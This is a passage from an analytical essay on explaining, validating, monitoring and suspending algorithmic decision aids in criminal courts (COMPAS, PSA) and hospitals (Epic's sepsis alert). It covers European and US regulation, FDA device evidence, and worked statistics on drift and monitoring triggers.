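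On the law-and-economics view, the right to an explanation depends on whether explanations are worth their cost. Suppose explaining each score costs $200 and prevents one wrong sentence in every 500 cases. The explanations are then worth paying for only if a wrong sentence costs society more than $100,000. Dworkin rejects this sort of trade-off because he thinks a person is entitled to win if the law is on his side, even if society is worse off as a result. But he doesn't think anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible.

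The dignitarian and relational theories explain why a defendant might feel wronged by a process that reached the right result without hearing him. They are less convincing if they allow inaccurate explanations. A defendant who spends his hearing disputing a factor that barely affected his score has taken part without contesting the main reasons for it. Metikoš and van Domselaar call this danger "procedural fetishism", and mention that a tool could profile people by ethnicity while its explanations make it appear unbiased.

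Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that defendants need explanations that are specific to their case and faithful to the model, and that courts may have to use interpretable models to provide them. They would accept some loss of accuracy in return, partly because a well-informed defendant can correct mistakes. This could work only if defendants catch enough mistakes to make up for the lost accuracy. Metikoš and van Domselaar themselves stress that many defendants have neither the expertise nor the money to do this, and they think courts have a duty to help.

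### Reasons for the decision instead of the algorithm

Some philosophers think a defendant should ask for a justification of the decision instead of an explanation of the algorithm. Their main premise is that algorithms usually work with proxies, such as an address or a credit score, which may predict well without being what makes a decision right or wrong. An explanation of the algorithm would reveal which proxies it used, but not whether the decision was correct.

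One proposal is to have a second program read an opaque tool's recommendation and write an argument for it, drawing on relevant evidence and moral principles. The argument needn't describe how the tool reached its recommendation, but it has to show why the recommendation is right. If it fails, the person making the decision has a reason to reject the recommendation. Part of the case for this is that we already expect such an argument at parole hearings. A prisoner refused parole wouldn't be satisfied to hear that the psychiatrist who assessed him is extremely reliable, because he would want to know why he is still dangerous.

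Such a program could hide discrimination behind respectable reasons. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, saying that his score is below 720, but refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. Defenders of justification reply that an auditor can discover the inconsistency by comparing the stated reasons across many cases. They add that reading the algorithm might not reveal whether it was unfair, since a model trained on data from an unjust society may use race or a proxy for it even when its predictions are accurate for every group.

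In sentencing, this is a good standard for the judge's own decision, because the law already requires her to justify it. It is less suited to replacing information about a score that influenced her. Suppose a man's score is high because someone else's arrests are on his record, and the second program's argument is that he is dangerous because he is unemployed and has dangerous friends. He may answer both points well and never find out about the arrests. He also sees only his own case, so he can't do the audit that would expose inconsistent reasons. The plan also works only if judges notice bad arguments, but a well-written argument for a wrong recommendation could make them more likely to accept it.

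### Judges are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, think we hold algorithms to a double standard. A judge's upbringing or mood may influence her decision without appearing in her written reasons. The parties argue about the reasons she gives, without inspecting her brain, and Zerilli and colleagues think similar reasons should be enough for an algorithm.

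We can't demand a complete causal account from a tool when we don't demand one from a judge. The Loomis case illustrates this. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody could check this. He may well have been right, but the Dane County trial suggests that scores influence some decisions, and a judge may not know which of his own decisions they influenced.

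However, the argument doesn't help COMPAS much, because a judge gives reasons that the defendant's lawyers can question during the hearing and a higher court can reject, whereas COMPAS gives a number. An error in a tool can also affect every court that uses it, while a judge's quirks affect only her own cases. If we do apply the same standard to both, the judge should at least have to say why she relied on the score. The best reason she could give would be good validation results from her own state, but a judge in Wisconsin had no such results.

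### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with secret scoring methods more directly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get the result from the customer's data. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the court called this "a genuine right to an explanation" and said the right's main purpose was to let people contest the decision.

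The right doesn't include a copy of the algorithm. The court said that a complex formula wouldn't be a sufficient explanation, because most people couldn't understand it. It suggested telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority over the customer's right. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see.

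This procedure would have suited Loomis, because a judge could have examined Northpointe's method in confidence and decided how much to tell him.

A European defendant in his position might not benefit from the ruling. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that this GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, and a judge who consults a score makes the decision herself. That limit isn't perfectly clear, because the Court of Justice held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. Criminal cases also fall mostly under a separate EU directive on data in law enforcement. Metikoš adds in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* that a right to an explanation is of little use if nobody can explain the model, so courts should settle what defendants will be able to learn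 before anyone builds the tool.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers tools that assist judges. It entitles a person affected by certain high-risk systems to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It doesn't expressly require anyone to explain how the system calculated its output. On a narrow reading, a court could comply by telling a defendant that it had consulted a risk score and had ruled out probation because of the score, his crime and his record. Loomis learned that much at his sentencing. A broader reading is possible because the Act's preamble says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a defendant can hardly contest a score if he knows only that the judge looked at it.

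### What validation gives the defendant

A good study of COMPAS in Wisconsin would have served Loomis's interest in accurate information. If COMPAS had predicted badly, his lawyer could have asked the judge to ignore it. If it had predicted well, the judge could at least have replaced "high risk" with a local rate of rearrest. Researchers could also have checked whether men and women with the same score had the same rearrest rate. With Northpointe's cooperation, they could have removed gender from the model to see whether the predictions got worse.

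But Buijsman points out that information about a system's performance helps people challenge the system as a whole, not an individual decision. If the study finds that 45% of people with Loomis's score are rearrested, that doesn't settle whether one of his twelve arrests is a mistake, whether a court may count his gender against him, or whether information about him that COMPAS doesn't use should change the judge's mind. To argue about these things, he needs a full list of inputs, a way to find out how a corrected fact would change his score, and a judge who gives reasons he can answer, all of which are possible without publishing the algorithm.

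Buijsman's own solution is to use opaque tools in ways that let people explain the final decision without mentioning the tools. He describes an insurance company where a program automatically approves the claims it scores highly, and an employee examines all the others without its help. The employee can therefore explain any rejection. A court could similarly use low scores to divert people from prison, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court permits, and keep all other scores from the judge. The judge could still guess that a defendant who hadn't been diverted didn't have a low score.

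## Limiting, monitoring and withdrawing a validated aid

A court that used only low risk scores, as Buijsman's insurance example suggests, would still have to decide how low a score must be, which defendants the scores apply to, and how long it may keep using them on the basis of an old validation study. Test results describe past cases, so someone has to decide how far, and for how long, they justify using the aid in new ones.

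### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues designed the Validity Case for this purpose, as a written argument that connects each claim an institution relies on to its evidence and to a permitted use. The vendor supplies evidence of what the tool can do and where it fails. The hospital or court has to show that this evidence applies to its patients or defendants, and an assessor judges whether the evidence supports the proposed use. The assessor should be independent if mistakes would be severe, if people dispute the assumptions, or if the institution has a motive to approve the tool.

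They illustrate their seven questions with a hiring model. The table applies the questions to version 2 of Epic's sepsis alert at the University of Michigan and to the PSA, the pretrial score, in Dane County.

| Question | Sepsis alert | Pretrial score |
|---|---|---|
| What claim supports the decision? | About 13% of patients with an alert develop sepsis during their stay | A stated share of local defendants with this score missed court or had a new arrest |
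| Do the records support that meaning? | Mostly, but the number of cases depends on the definition of sepsis | Yes for missed court dates, but arrests are a doubtful measure of offending |
| What could undermine the claim? | Doctors' own orders may raise the score | Nobody knows how defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Researchers tested the alert on this hospital's patients | Researchers ran a trial in this court |
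| What reliance is justified? | Examining flagged patients, but not skipping checks on the others | Telling the judge the local rates, but not recommending cash bail |
| Who answers a challenge? | A named doctor responsible for the alert | A judge who can correct both the score and the bail order |
| When must reliance change? | After a new model version, a new definition of sepsis or a drop in sensitivity | After a change in bail law, arrest policy or scoring |

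The assessor then reaches one of four findings about each claim. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or drop it. If the meaning is clear but the evidence is insufficient, the institution must collect more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, the institution must suspend the tool and reconsider the decisions it affected.

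The sepsis alert would probably get limited approval. The PSA would get several findings, because people make several claims for it. Arrest records can't support the claim that a defendant is dangerous. The local rates could get limited approval. The claim that the bail recommendations improve decisions needs more evidence, since the trial found no significant benefit. Mukundan and colleagues warn against averaging such findings into a single risk score, which would let a strong result on one question hide a failure on another.

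The people who use the tool also need to know the limits on its use. The Michigan results left out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count. The permission shouldn't cover that hour, and the nurse's screen should make this clear, because a restriction that appears only in technical documents may have little effect on what she does.

### How strong the evidence has to be

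Mukundan and colleagues set no universal accuracy threshold. They want the assessor to consider how severe the errors are, who suffers them, whether anyone can reverse them and what the alternatives are. Some of this fits into a simple formula. Let *B* be the good done by acting on a correct flag and *C* the harm done by acting on a wrong one. Acting on flags does more good than harm if

PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C, or equivalently PPV > C / (B + C)

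where PPV is the positive predictive value. Suppose a hospital thinks that one useful examination is worth ten needless ones. The break-even value is then 1/11, or about 9%, and Michigan's 13% is high enough. (*B* has to be the average good that the alert adds, so it shrinks if nurses have already noticed most of the flagged patients.)

A smaller hospital might test the alert itself and find that 13 of 100 alerts are correct. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 21%, which includes values below break-even. Mukundan and colleagues would ask whether the same action is justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. Using the alert isn't justified at the low end of this interval, so the hospital should test more alerts first. If it considered one useful examination worth 20 needless ones, break-even would be about 5%, below the whole interval, and it could start using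 the alert immediately.

The same rule is much harder to satisfy for detention. In the earlier invented example, judges released only 40 of the 200 defendants in the top risk group, so the rearrest rate for the whole group could have been anywhere from 8% to 88%. A court that would jail people at a risk of 80% but not at 20% can't justify jailing this group on that evidence. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help, whereas the small hospital only needs more alerts.

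### Drift

A tool can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. This *drift* can result from changes in the people it assesses, in professional practice or in record-keeping. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) makes reliability in a changing world part of the minimum standard for high-stakes use.

If a hospital opens a transplant unit, a sepsis model trained on other patients may miss cases there, because many transplant patients take drugs that suppress the immune system and may develop sepsis without the usual fever. If a new policy requires nurses to order a lactate test for everyone with a fever, a model that had learned to treat the order as a sign of a worried doctor will give high scores to many patients nobody is worried about.

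A change in how a hospital records an outcome can look like a change in the model's performance. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had a higher AUROC but a lower positive predictive value under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis than under Sepsis-3. A hospital that switched from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 could therefore see AUROC rise and positive predictive value fall, even with the same model and the same patients.

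If a court starts sending text reminders, defendants at every risk score may become more likely to appear, and the old rates of missed appearances will then overstate the risk. The AUROC might hardly change, so the court needs to check calibration too. It should also repeat both checks for each group, since text reminders don't help people without phones.

Outcomes take time to arrive, especially in court. Institutions can get an earlier warning by tracking an aid's inputs and the share of people it flags. If a laboratory changes its units and sepsis alerts double overnight, the hospital can tell that something is wrong without waiting for the diagnoses.

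### Choosing a trigger

An institution should decide in advance what result would make it act, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad one. But monthly figures also vary by chance. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and its alert normally catches 70% of them. The table compares two rules for detecting a fall in sensitivity to 60%.

| Act if the alert catches | Chance of acting when nothing has changed | Chance of acting if sensitivity has fallen to 60% |
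|---|---|---|
| 28 or fewer of 50 cases in one month | 2.5% | 33% |
| 194 or fewer of 300 cases in six months | 2.5% | 96% |

The monthly rule misses the fall two times in three, and over a year it has about a one in four chance of at least one false trigger. The six-month rule is much more reliable, but by the time it detects the fall, the alert will have missed about 30 extra patients. A sensible compromise is to investigate after a bad month but suspend the alert only on stronger evidence, since patients lose the alert's benefits while it is off.

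Neither rule is much use for small groups. If five of the monthly cases occur in patients who don't speak English, the hospital needs five years to collect 300 such cases.

### Monitoring a tool that changes outcomes

These calculations assume that the alert doesn't affect who develops sepsis. In the invented group of 1,000 patients, the model raised 140 alerts and caught 35 of 50 cases. Suppose nurses now respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in 10 of those 35 patients. The records will contain 25 correct alerts and 15 missed cases, so the measured sensitivity falls from 70% to 62.5% and the positive predictive value from 25% to 18%. These drops could set off the trigger.

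In court, using the tool can leave some defendants with no outcome to check its predictions against. If judges detain more people with high scores, they will release only the high scorers who seem safest to them. Fewer of these people may be arrested, and the score will then seem to exaggerate the risk.

The best remedy is to keep withholding the score in a random share of cases while still recording it. Dane County did this during its trial, but then started printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. Had it kept withholding the score in a random tenth of cases, it could have gone on measuring the score's effect. Withholding is easy to defend when nobody knows whether a tool helps, but much harder when the tool is a sepsis alert that doctors believe saves lives. A hospital could instead have experts review a sample of charts to see which flagged patients already had an infection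 when treatment began, though the experts would sometimes disagree.

Mukundan and colleagues would also monitor how often staff override the tool and what happens when someone asks for a review. A drop in overrides may mean either that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking it.

### Suspending the tool and reopening decisions

In a talk about what hospitals should settle before they introduce an AI device, Marcus Schabacker, head of the healthcare nonprofit ECRI, asked, "Who has the authority?" Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes the authority to override a single output, to suspend the tool across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to use again. A night nurse can ignore one alert but probably can't switch off the system, so she needs to know whom to call. Staff also need a plan for working without the tool, particularly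 if they have come to depend on it.

Stopping a faulty tool doesn't help the people it has already affected. Mukundan and colleagues say that a systemic defect requires an institution to reconsider all similar cases. Suppose a court discovers that for eight months its software counted dismissed charges as convictions. It should recalculate every score from that period, find the defendants whose recommendation would have been different, and offer them new hearings, starting with those still in jail. It should also tell any agency that received the wrong scores. The court can do all this only if it kept each score with its inputs and the software version.

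When a decision aid's mistakes can't be reversed, more of the protection has to come from testing it before use. A hospital that discovers a fault in a cancer tool can call patients back for another scan, but that would be too late for a patient whose sepsis it missed last month.

The Validity Case is itself untested. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether different assessors would reach consistent findings or whether people would get effective remedies, and that a completed template guarantees nothing. A rural court may also have nobody who can choose a trigger, unlike a large university hospital, which has statisticians who can.

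### What FDA authorization adds

Hospitals may not be able to rely on FDA authorization for much of this work. The agency had authorized about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most had only to show substantial equivalence to an existing device.

Few of these devices have evidence that they help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) links only 34 of the devices authorized by December 5, 2025 to a registered trial. Three of the 34 trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's breakdown lists four as retrospective. The count probably misses some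 trials because it relies on registration links in the FDA's summaries. But even if the true number were ten times higher, only about a quarter of the devices would have a trial.

Weaker evidence is more common. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that half of the devices had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA authorized them. Most of these studies used existing records, and only 2% were randomized trials.

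AI-enabled medical devices without clinical studies or reported validation seem more likely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, including 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

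That comparison may overstate how protective clinical studies are. Ren and colleagues also found that 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. After adjusting for such differences, they estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

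Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because they happen only after somebody notices a fault. A model that misses too many cases may show no sign of it. Only a large study of hospital records revealed how many cases version 1 of Epic's model missed at Michigan. The most frequently reported problem among recalled devices was that people hadn't used them as their makers expected, which a test of the software alone would not reveal.

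### Models that their makers update

The FDA normally assesses a fixed version of a device, and a maker who changes it significantly has to apply again. This would discourage makers from improving AI devices, so Congress authorized *predetermined change control plans* in 2022. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must carry out the changes exactly as planned. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

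Fibresolve looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, on CT scans. Version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if any of these are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Their plan required them to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points in sensitivity or specificity.

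| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it flagged | 29 of 217 (13.4%) | 26 of 217 (12.0%) |

The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed easily.

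The margin was generous, though, because a true loss of nearly 10 points, about a quarter of version 1's sensitivity, could have passed in a large enough study. Comparing updates with the original version does stop small losses from adding up. But the patients came from studies that enrolled them between 2005 and 2018, so the comparison couldn't detect drift since then. Both versions also found only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung function. A hospital should tell its doctors that a negative result does little to rule out disease in those patients, and should repeat its local tests after the update even though the FDA requires no new application.

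Monitoring after sale is less developed. In a 2025 draft quoted by HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA says that performance "may change or degrade over time" and that makers should generally have a monitoring plan. According to MedTech Dive, an FDA official said in April 2026 that the agency planned to finalize the draft. Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices in use. ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that it had an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker was still looking for hospitals to help design the method, and he gave no timetable. A draft from international regulators, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), makes monitoring and "sunsetting" (retiring a device) separate steps in a device's life.

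### The European duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act will legally require more of these steps for tools it classes as high-risk. In Mukundan and colleagues' summary of the main duties, Articles 9 and 10 cover risk management, testing, bias and data quality, and Articles 13 to 15 cover information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 10 also addresses assumptions about what the data measure, so a developer who trains a court tool on arrests should have to consider whether arrests measure offending. An accuracy requirement alone wouldn't oblige the developer to do this.

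These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published on July 24, 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), postponed them:

| Tools | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk tools for courts and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

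Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the earlier date covers the administration of justice, and the law firm Cooley lists medical devices under the later one. By September 2, 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

Device makers had lobbied to follow only the rules for medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Omnibus didn't grant this, although some low-risk devices that makers certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk class. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) explains that the Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 might exempt medical devices from the high-risk duties. The date when those duties begin is therefore less certain for hospitals than for courts.

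### Who checks pretrial tools in the United States

No American agency authorizes pretrial tools the way the FDA authorizes medical devices, so the checks depend on the state and often on the county. California's requirement of regular validation is stricter in one respect than FDA authorization, which doesn't show that a device works on a particular hospital's patients. Wisconsin's Supreme Court called for monitoring the risk tools used at sentencing, but let judges consider COMPAS scores without waiting for a local study.

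Elsewhere, testing has often followed adoption. Most of New Mexico's judicial districts had already introduced the PSA when researchers published a validation of it for the state's courts. The best-known audit of COMPAS came from journalists.

Through a recall, every hospital with a faulty device can be told to correct it or stop using it. Pretrial tools have no equivalent, so a county that finds a fault in a widely used score can stop using it, but can't make other counties do the same.

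Lee and colleagues suggest giving medical devices time-limited clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Courts could do the same for their decision aids without waiting for a national regulator. In New Mexico, missing records kept researchers from comparing the PSA's errors by race. A time-limited approval would have let the courts use the score while they collected better data, but would have required them to stop if the comparison was still impossible when the approval expired.
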